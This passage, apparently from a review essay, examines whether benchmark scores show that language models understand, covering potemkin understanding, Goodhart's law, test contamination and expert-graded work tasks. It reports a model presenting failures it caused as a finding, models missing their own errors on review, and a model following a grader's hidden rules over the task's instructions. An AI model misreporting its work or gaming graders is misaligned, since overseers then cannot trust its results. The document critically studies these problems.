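A similar network could be drawn up for understanding. In people, it would connect success on new problems, the ability to explain and to spot errors, and the feeling of having understood, which the studies of readers found to be weakly related to the rest. Researchers could leave out the feeling and test whether the other elements are related in the same way in models. If they are, that would be evidence of understanding as an ability, but it would not show whether models experience understanding.

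#### When every score rises with size

Correlations between test scores across language models are weak evidence of a single underlying ability, because something else may raise all the scores together. If every pupil in a school from age five to eighteen took the same tests, scores in vocabulary, long division and the high jump would all correlate, because older children do better at all three. A statistician who tried to extract one hidden ability from those results would mostly be measuring age.

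For language models, the counterpart of age is size, the number of weights. Psychologists usually look for hidden abilities with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few unobserved quantities plus random error. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers apply such a model to language models, the main "ability" they extract is largely a proxy for size. Computer scientists use a different method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. They compress many scores into a few numbers and use those to forecast results on new tasks. But this method ignores measurement error, so it treats every quirk of a benchmark as part of the ability.

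Kearns combines the two in what he calls the structured capabilities model. A system's size helps predict each of its abilities, the abilities predict its scores, and every score contains some error. A large system that does badly on logic puzzles for its size can then get a low estimate for that ability, even though it beats most small systems. Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from a public leaderboard. His model fitted the data better than the latent factor model, after a penalty for complexity, and no longer had a dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method.

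That last result is the most useful because it is a small test of predictive validity, though it doesn't show that the abilities are forms of understanding. Kearns hopes that with many benchmarks the faults of each will average out, by the law of large numbers, but this works only if the faults are independent. If all the benchmarks are public and have short answers that a script can check, a model that is good at public questions with short answers will look capable on all of them.

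A factor that tracks model size may still reflect something real. Older children understand more than younger ones, and larger models may also understand more than smaller ones. But the factor adds no information beyond the number of weights.

### From the score to the work

A firm that reads about a model's bar exam score wants to know whether it can rely on the model's legal research. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that people usually use a chain of inferences to get from the score to a conclusion about the research, and that such a chain can fail even when every study behind it is sound.

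He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Call something "grue" if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but "green" implies that emeralds first examined later will be green, while "grue" implies that they will be blue. Goodman called a pattern projectible if we may extend it to new cases, and observations alone don't settle which patterns are projectible. A high score on legal questions likewise fits "reasons well about law", "answers legal questions when the relevant texts are supplied" and "recognises familiar types of question". These descriptions imply different results only on new kinds of work, such as a request that requires finding the current law.

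Reynolds then gives two examples of chains that break. In the first, a model in one study answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the texts are supplied, and lawyers in another study catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts by a research tool. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos will be reliable. If the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both studies are right, because nothing in the draft reveals the omission and the lawyers aren't looking for one.

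These numbers are invented, but Reynolds cites a real case. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because they drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The second failure is subtler, because here the two studies do fit together. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the memo still has one after review. The firm wants the chance of a defective memo given the score:

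P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), added up over the possible values of D.

One study estimates P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. The other estimates P(Z | D), how often a draft defect survives review. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), which equals P(Z | D) only if reviewers catch defects equally well whatever the system's score.

Suppose a high-scoring system writes 10 defective memos in 100 and a low-scoring one writes 40. The first mostly leaves out cases, which reviewers find hard to notice, and they catch 5 of its 10 defective memos. The second invents citations, and reviewers catch all 40. Overall they catch 45 of 50, or 90%. Applying that average to both systems would lead us to expect 1 defective memo in 100 to get past review from the first and 4 from the second. The actual numbers are 5 and 0, so more defective memos get past review from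 the system with the higher score.

Reynolds proposes auditing each point in the chain where two studies should meet. The auditor writes down the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period that each study covers. If any of these differ, someone must provide evidence that the difference doesn't matter. If they all match, the auditor still has to check whether the studies share assumptions or data, and whether something like the type of defect changes the result. Reynolds grants that Kane's approach to validity already has room for all this, but he adds a way to find the gaps when different people did the studies.

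He also points out that a firm can often skip the chain. It can take a sample of its own research requests, have the tool and the lawyers handle them, and count the defects in the final memos. The count would be good evidence about this tool in this firm, but it wouldn't support the claim that the model understands law. The firm could reasonably decide that it doesn't need to know whether the model does.

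### When experts grade the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work and could compare the results with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave the tasks to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

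Models with close scores on the index can have opposite strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the scores of two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra (166) and Claude Fable 5.1 (164). GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two models tied at 65% in an earlier round of Epoch's work tasks, in October. The two models are close on both the index and the grades, but only the grades compare them with what an employee would have to deliver.

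The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few of them can move the average a long way. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the grades therefore leave out work the models already do well.

Results from other benchmarks based on professional work bear on convergent validity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but rates it bad at software engineering. That is consistent with the weakness Lee found in the earlier GPT-6 Astra using tests written by different people. There may still be no single ability to do real work, since an organisation that plans research projects and draws charts needs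 different abilities from a model than a chip designer does.

#### What the graders noticed

The examples are more informative than the averages. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A script that checked for a results section, a chart and correctly computed percentages would have passed the report, but the grader noticed that the failures were caused by GPT-6 Astra's mistake in setting the limit.

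Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it included so much information that the point was lost. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Treating a setup flaw as a finding and obscuring the point of a chart are both failures to see what matters in a piece of work and why. These look like failures of understanding, and a model has little chance to make them on questions with one short correct answer.

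An expert's grade is still a proxy for the model's understanding. Epoch's graders worked from a rubric, a list of requirements, and the 65% is the share that the output met. Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks. But the grade also depends on human understanding, because whoever wrote the rubric and judged the output against it had to understand the work.

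Her understanding is hard to replace when nobody has noticed the flaw before. But once someone has noticed that a low output limit can spoil an experiment, anyone can write a script that checks every later experiment for cut-off answers.

Researchers can also train a model to imitate expert judgement. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The scientists therefore judged partly by patterns that a model could learn from examples.

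But the scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. A model that learned to predict their ratings could have learned that preference along with their insight, and its agreement with them wouldn't distinguish the two. Expert judgement needs validating for the same reason that a benchmark does. Giving graders something to compare with can limit their discretion. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI system's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

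### The case for benchmarks

Anyone can talk to a model for an hour and form an impression of how much it understands. Kearns calls this method neither very scalable nor scientific. Most benchmarks are public, so others can rerun them, and every model gets the same questions and scoring. Someone relying on an impression can't pass it on to others or be sure of forming it again next week, and she probably asked the next model different questions.

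Branford and Kraft think that many benchmarks are useless or misleading and that companies exploit them for marketing, but they accept that the field so far lacks a better alternative. Benchmarks also leave a public record that critics can examine, which private impressions do not. Bean and colleagues, for example, were able to review 445 benchmarks using their published descriptions.

Benchmarks vary in openness, however. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Keeping questions secret to prevent contamination makes a benchmark harder to check.

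Benchmarks are public, repeatable and the same for everyone, but these qualities mostly make them reliable. A bathroom scale has the same qualities, and it doesn't measure height. Weight is some evidence of height, because taller people tend to be heavier, but somebody had to measure both to find that out. Similarly, a benchmark's repeatability makes it possible to find out what its scores correlate with, but researchers still have to make the comparison.

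There are also options between a benchmark and a private impression. An expert can write down her reasons, grade the work without knowing which model produced it, and have a colleague grade it again. Agüera y Arcas's sense that LaMDA understood him was private, but he published his test sentences, so anyone can try them on another model.

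## Why exams made for people can mislead about machines

A teacher can learn a lot from a short exam because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that exams written for people depend on this, and that they are valid for language models only if models misunderstand things the way people do. A model that passes such an exam on a concept but misinterprets the concept elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", named after Potemkin villages, which were façades with no real village behind them.

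### Two poems that sort people

The argument starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that the only f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself.

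Suppose people only ever interpret "haiku" in one of four ways, and an examiner has three poems to show them. Poem A has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, poem B has 5, 8 and 5, and poem C has 7, 5 and 5.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Poem A | Poem B | Poem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*): lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person: any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
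| Person: three lines with 17 syllables in total | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model: lines of 5, 7 and 5 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Poems A and C form a keystone set because only someone with the correct interpretation judges both correctly. The person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 wrongly rejects A, and the other two mistaken people wrongly accept C.

The imaginary model in the last row counts tokens, the pieces of words it reads, instead of syllables. In A and C each token happens to be one syllable, so the model gets both right. In B, a line of eight syllables has seven tokens, so the model wrongly accepts the poem, which shows that its understanding of haiku is potemkin understanding.

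Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, but a weaker condition is enough, namely that no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f* on all of S. Poems B and C also form a keystone set for people, and they reveal the model's misunderstanding because it gets B wrong. The examiner's choice of pair therefore affects the result for this model, though not for people.

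So a potemkin shows that one set of questions fails for one model. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and conclude that the high rates they found "invalidate using existing benchmarks as measures of understanding". That doesn't follow for every benchmark, since some may contain questions like poem B. But nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand things, so an examiner can't easily tell whether her exam contains such questions.

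### Models that could define but not use

To find out how common potemkins are, the team tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe older models.

A correct definition of a concept served as the keystone. The models then had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate new examples under given conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one of the paper's illustrations, GPT-4o correctly explains that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it then gives an impossible one. Any length between 5 and 9 would work.

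The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale because the team doubled the error rate so that guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

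The doubling has misled readers, including a critic on an online forum who halved all three figures, which makes generation and editing look twice as good as they were. According to the paper's caption, only the classification values are scaled, and the detailed results confirm this. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have generation rates of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which makes sense only if they failed every time. Another version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives 0.44 for classification, but this looks like a misprint, since the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

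The averages also hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the psychological ones. The psychological examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is debatable, and a model that agrees with the dissenting psychologist hasn't necessarily misunderstood the term.

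Some generation tasks tested more than the concept. A model might have to write a paradox that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". One condition for symmetric games was that no number appear twice in the two players' combined payoffs. No symmetric game can meet this condition if it is read literally, because both players get the same payoff whenever they make the same choice.

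### When a model grades itself

The benchmark needed experts to label answers. Mancoridis and colleagues also devised two tests that don't need expert labels, because they compare a model's responses with its other responses. They ran these tests on nine models.

For the incoherence test, a model wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each was an example. Overall, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A model that contradicts itself doesn't quite fit the formal framework, in which an interpretation gives each string a single value. If it writes a slant rhyme and then classifies it as a non-example, it has given the same string two values.

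The other test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them and, in a new prompt, graded its answers. Because some models mark every answer correct, the team also had each model insert a subtle error into an answer and grade the result. A consistent model would accept the original answers and reject the altered ones. The models did the opposite in 31% of cases, from 18% for Claude 3.5 to 43% for Gemini 2.0.

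| Measure | Printed figure | Doubled? | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | yes | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | yes | 11% |
| Self-grading | 0.62 | yes | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the self-grading result a lower bound. Whenever the grade is unexpected, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the test misses every case in which a model approves its own wrong answer. Their reasoning is sound for the 31%, but doubling it to 0.62 does not give a lower bound on the share of questions that went wrong.

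It is also a bound on mistakes, and a mistake isn't always a misunderstanding. In the paper's example, a Claude model generates a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, then marks the answer wrong. Plenty of people who know what a cousin is would make the same mistake.

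If both tests measured understanding of concepts, models that did badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two results is about −0.5. Gemini 2.0, for example, rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but had the worst result for self-grading. With so few models, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the two tests measure the same thing.

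### Whether people would do any better

No people took the benchmark, which is its most serious weakness. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard, and they print examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. But examples picked for being strange can't show how often people fail. The models' 40% failure rate on the editing tasks would be alarming if people who can define these concepts failed 5% of them, but hardly worth reporting if those people failed 35%.

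People sometimes define concepts they can't use. Many physics students can state Newton's first law and still expect a moving object to stop when nothing pushes it. This doesn't refute the formal argument, because by definition only someone who understands a concept can pass its keystone set, but it suggests that a definition often isn't a keystone. If so, the benchmark measured a gap between defining a concept and using it. People have this gap too, and nobody knows how much larger it was in these models.

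Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried longer exams. They counted a model as understanding a concept if, after passing the keystone questions, it also correctly answered ten further questions about examples. Models met this standard 19% of the time when the keystone was only a definition, and 40% of the time when it also included four correct classifications. They call this gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, and the four extra questions made the exam considerably more informative. If a model's mistakes are independent, meeting the standard 40% of the time requires about 91% accuracy on each question, compared with about 85% for meeting it 19% of the time.

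Exam results also provide some direct evidence about whether models go wrong where people do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to try out new exam questions on models instead of people. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but the match varies widely between subjects and tests. Models' answers also vary less than people's, and smaller models sometimes resemble people more closely than larger ones do. So F_l and F_h probably differ. However, these studies mostly compare which questions are hard, and a person and a model can fail the same question for different reasons.

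### The gap in models of 2026

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the benchmark to newer models and to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to use the rule in five other ways:

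- write it as a computer program, which served as the definition;
- say which of five new pairs follow it;
- make up a new pair;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The researchers tested five models on 400 public puzzles. The last two columns of the table below cover only puzzles for which a model's program gave the correct output for all the examples and the test grid.

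| Model | Solved the ordinary puzzle | Passed all five other tasks | Misjudged a pair after a working program | Made an invalid pair after a working program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 3% | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 7% | 18% |

Much of the fall from the first column to the second is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tasks 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. The last two columns are more comparable to potemkin rates, and are well below the older models' 28% and 40%. The gap doesn't measure progress, because the concepts and tasks are different and some of these models had probably seen the public puzzles in training.

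On 50 new puzzles that the team made, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. After writing a program that was counted as correct, the models made up an invalid pair in 51 of 128 cases, again 40%. However, only 67 of the 128 programs passed a fuller check on many newly generated grids, so at least 61 were wrong or incomplete. A model that makes an invalid pair from an incomplete rule may be applying that rule consistently.

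Beger and colleagues say the models frequently contradicted rules they had stated correctly. On the public puzzles, a model's wrong answers matched its own working program only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer always disagrees with the program when the program is right about that pair. If we count right answers as well, the models' answers contradicted their programs in about 8% of cases. The models also did each task in a new conversation, without the program, and had to work out the rule again from the examples, so some of the contradictions may come from failing to find the rule a second time rather than failing to apply it.

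*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem by having models make predictions from rules they had written themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar physics and worked out the laws. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed instead of an ever-increasing one. Each model then received its rules in a fresh session and used them to predict what would happen in new situations.

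The models passed every required stage in 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented one. In the last world, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When they reviewed their own work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. Physics students who revert to everyday intuitions about motion make a similar mistake, so this failure may be less alien than the idea of a potemkin suggests.

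Even recognising a definition can be harder for a model than producing one. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) showed five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with subtly falsified versions. Most models spotted the false definitions well but also rejected many correct ones, whereas the team had expected them to accept nearly all the correct definitions and miss many of the false ones. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway.

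Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, but an expert could object that other kinds of machine-learning model have hyperparameters too. As with the psychologists' labels, a model's answer that differs from the answer key may reflect something the key leaves out.

### How to interpret an inconsistent model

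A model that defines a concept and then misuses it might not understand the concept at all, understand it only partly, or understand it in a way that people don't. The results don't fit the first possibility well. Even the models of 2025 classified 72% of the examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and luck can't explain how a model produces a valid grid pair for a new rule in most attempts. Surface cues might explain some of the success at classification, but they help less with making a new example.

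We would naturally conclude that a person with such results partly understood the rule, and one experiment suggests that this conclusion fits models too. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it again. When they gave it each of the five tasks once, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials. When they gave it a single type of task five times, the figure was 20.2%. Without the task of making up new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So GPT-5.4 failed almost as often when it repeated one kind of task as when it switched between kinds. This looks more like an unreliable grasp of the rule than a misinterpretation that only certain questions expose, although the experiment covered only 20 puzzles and one model.

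Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, defend the third possibility. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, where a new panel arrives each morning and reads the notes left behind. Some jurors reason well and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to return a single verdict. So it may reach a good verdict through poor reasoning, or a bad one because the jurors who reasoned well were overruled.

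If that is right, an examiner can't infer from a model's good explanation that the model will also predict and diagnose well, or from a bad explanation that it won't. Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also contain many competing processes, but argue that in people the abilities that go with understanding occur together reliably enough for the inference to work. This is plausible, but measuring how reliably they occur together requires a human baseline, and neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Beger and colleagues have one.

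How people describe the inconsistency also depends on what they think understanding is. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who allow almost no ridiculous answers, would say that a model that explains the triangle rule and then breaks it doesn't understand the rule. Someone with a model-based account could say that the model has the right rule but sometimes fails to use it, like the imaginary person who knows Newton's law and misapplies it. Lin suggests asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform, which avoids choosing between human-like understanding and none.

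## What happens to a measure when systems are optimised for it

Suppose the developers of the imaginary haiku model, which counts tokens instead of syllables, learn that it wrongly accepts poem B. To raise its score, they add the poem to its training data with the label "not a haiku". The model now judges A, B and C correctly but still counts tokens, so poem B no longer reveals the misunderstanding.

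Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a former adviser to the Bank of England. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply because it had moved in step with things they cared about, such as spending. These relationships then broke down, and seemed to do so most for the quantities the banks had targeted. One reason is that financial firms can invent new kinds of asset that a target doesn't cover. In a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart wrote that a relationship of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a humorous, throwaway line, in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018).

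The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, which people quote more often, is that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a measure can get worse without becoming worthless. How much worse it gets depends on what people do to raise the score.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric, such as a test score, can diverge from a goal, such as understanding.

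Selecting for high scores on any imperfect measure also selects for luck, even when nobody cheats. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. If a school picks the highest-scoring of 500 pupils, it has probably found someone who understands the subject well and also had a lucky day, so her mark overstates her understanding.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores go beyond the range in which anyone checked the measure. Among ordinary people, those who know more French words usually understand French better. But in 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who didn't speak French, won the French-language Scrabble world championship after memorising the permitted words.

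In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. She coaches them in general test-taking skills, such as ruling out unlikely options. The scores will probably correlate less afterwards, because she has changed one of the traits behind the correlation. The pupils may also score higher without understanding any more.

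Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, customers compare the benchmark scores of language models, so a company that sells them has a reason to train its models on questions like those in the benchmark, whether or not this helps the models understand anything.

### How much a high score is worth

A simple model shows how test-specific skill weakens a score as evidence. Let a system's score be s = U + N, where U is its understanding and N is skill that helps only on this test, such as familiarity with the format. Set the average of each to 0, and choose the units so that U has a variance of 1. Let v be the variance of N. If U and N are independent, the covariance of U and s is 1 and the variance of s is 1 + v. If both also follow a normal distribution, the expected understanding of a system with score s is

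E(U | s) = s / (1 + v).

For a score of 2, expected understanding is 1.6 when v = 0.25 but only 0.5 when v = 3. The system almost certainly understands more than average when v = 0.25, but the chance drops to about 72% when v = 3. This is partly because scores are more spread out when v is larger, so a score of 2 is less unusual. For a system two standard deviations above the average score, expected understanding falls less, from about 1.8 to 1.

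*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' theorem corrects for it. Dividing by 1 + v is that correction, but it requires knowing v, and it depends on the model's other assumptions:

- The average of N is 0. If every developer trains for the test and N rises by 1 across the board, a score of 2 with v = 0.25 implies an expected understanding of 0.8 instead of 1.6. The ranking of the systems stays the same, so nobody comparing them would notice.
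- N follows a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that Goodhart's law is weak in that case. If extreme values of N are common enough, though, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal.
- U and N are independent. If developers of weaker systems train harder for the test, U and N are negatively correlated. With v = 3, a correlation below about −0.58 means that a higher score predicts less understanding.

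### Test questions in the training data

The simplest source of test-specific skill is having seen the questions during training. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), training data may contain a test question word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from or a discussion of the benchmark. All of these inflate scores, by different amounts. Developers can search their data for exact matches, but these searches miss paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search the data at all, so they look for signs in the model that it has seen the questions. One method uses the order of the questions in a published test file, which is arbitrary. A model that consistently assigns this order a higher probability than shuffled ones has probably seen the file. The method misses questions that appeared in the training data separately or as paraphrases.

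In experiments with small models, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including even one copy of a mathematics test in the training data pushed the models' prediction error on that test below the floor expected from ordinary training. The largest model had only 344 million weights, so the threshold may be different for large models. Contaminated models' performance also fell more than that of other models when they had to choose words more randomly or write longer solutions. That makes sense if they were partly reciting memorised solutions, since one mistake may disrupt the recall of what follows.

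*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four recent base models (models with pre-training but no post-training) would recite benchmark questions. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They checked the extra text for other questions from the same benchmark. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out programming problems in their original order and reproduced the typo "examble".

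The team then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every answer to a leaked question as wrong. HumanEval tests programming, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues examined.

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
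| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 73.8% | 4.4% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 96.3% | 80.1% |

ERNIE falls from first place to last under this adjustment, which is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. The published figures also allow a gentler comparison between leaked questions and the rest. On GSM8K, ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. On HumanEval, it solved all 158 leaked problems and also the other six. A model that recites a question must have seen it, but it might have solved it anyway. However, ERNIE may also have seen the other questions without reciting them, so 86% isn't a reliable estimate of its ability.

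Recitation is rare in some other settings. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) had models fill in missing passages from public texts, and fewer than 0.15% of about 1.28 million responses came close to the original wording. This rules out widespread copying but not subtler kinds of familiarity with the texts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends on the benchmark's age and how widely its questions have spread. On an old benchmark, the few hard questions that haven't leaked provide most of the remaining information.

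### New and altered questions

New questions can separate memory from ability. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of roughly a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models' scores fell only slightly. The same year, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problem, and fell sharply when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problems.

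Today's models show a similar weakness on much harder work. MaxxBench alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, by changing the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. In *Benchleaking*'s tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch to avoid contamination, but that protects a benchmark only until people can train for it.

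The team attributes the drop to "benchmaxxing", or optimising for a benchmark without training on its actual questions, for example by generating similar ones. The drop might also have occurred because the altered tasks are harder. Testing human programmers, or models trained before DeepSWE came out, on both versions would help to separate the two explanations. Both models still solved most of the altered tasks, which they would not have done by repeating memorised solutions.

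Terminal-Bench, which uses hidden tests to grade an agent's work on a computer, provides more specific evidence. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. It listed at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. When solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on one.

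A model could guess conventional vocal ranges from general musical knowledge, and the earlier model's six cases suggest that some hidden rules are guessable. But guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between two such similar models. In an earlier experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the rule. It had apparently learned the grader's criteria so well that it followed them instead of the task's instructions.

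Test makers can also check directly whether a model has memorised the questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce part of a multiple-choice question, such as a wrong option, that they couldn't work out from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this much less often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmarks. They still sometimes reproduced parts of the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorisation.

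### Choosing which scores to publish

A company can also raise its published scores without changing its models. If it tests ten equally good versions whose scores differ only by luck, the best score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the company can publish that score alone. In 2025, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, before it released Llama 4. With 27 equally good versions, the best score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the best version's lead may be genuine.

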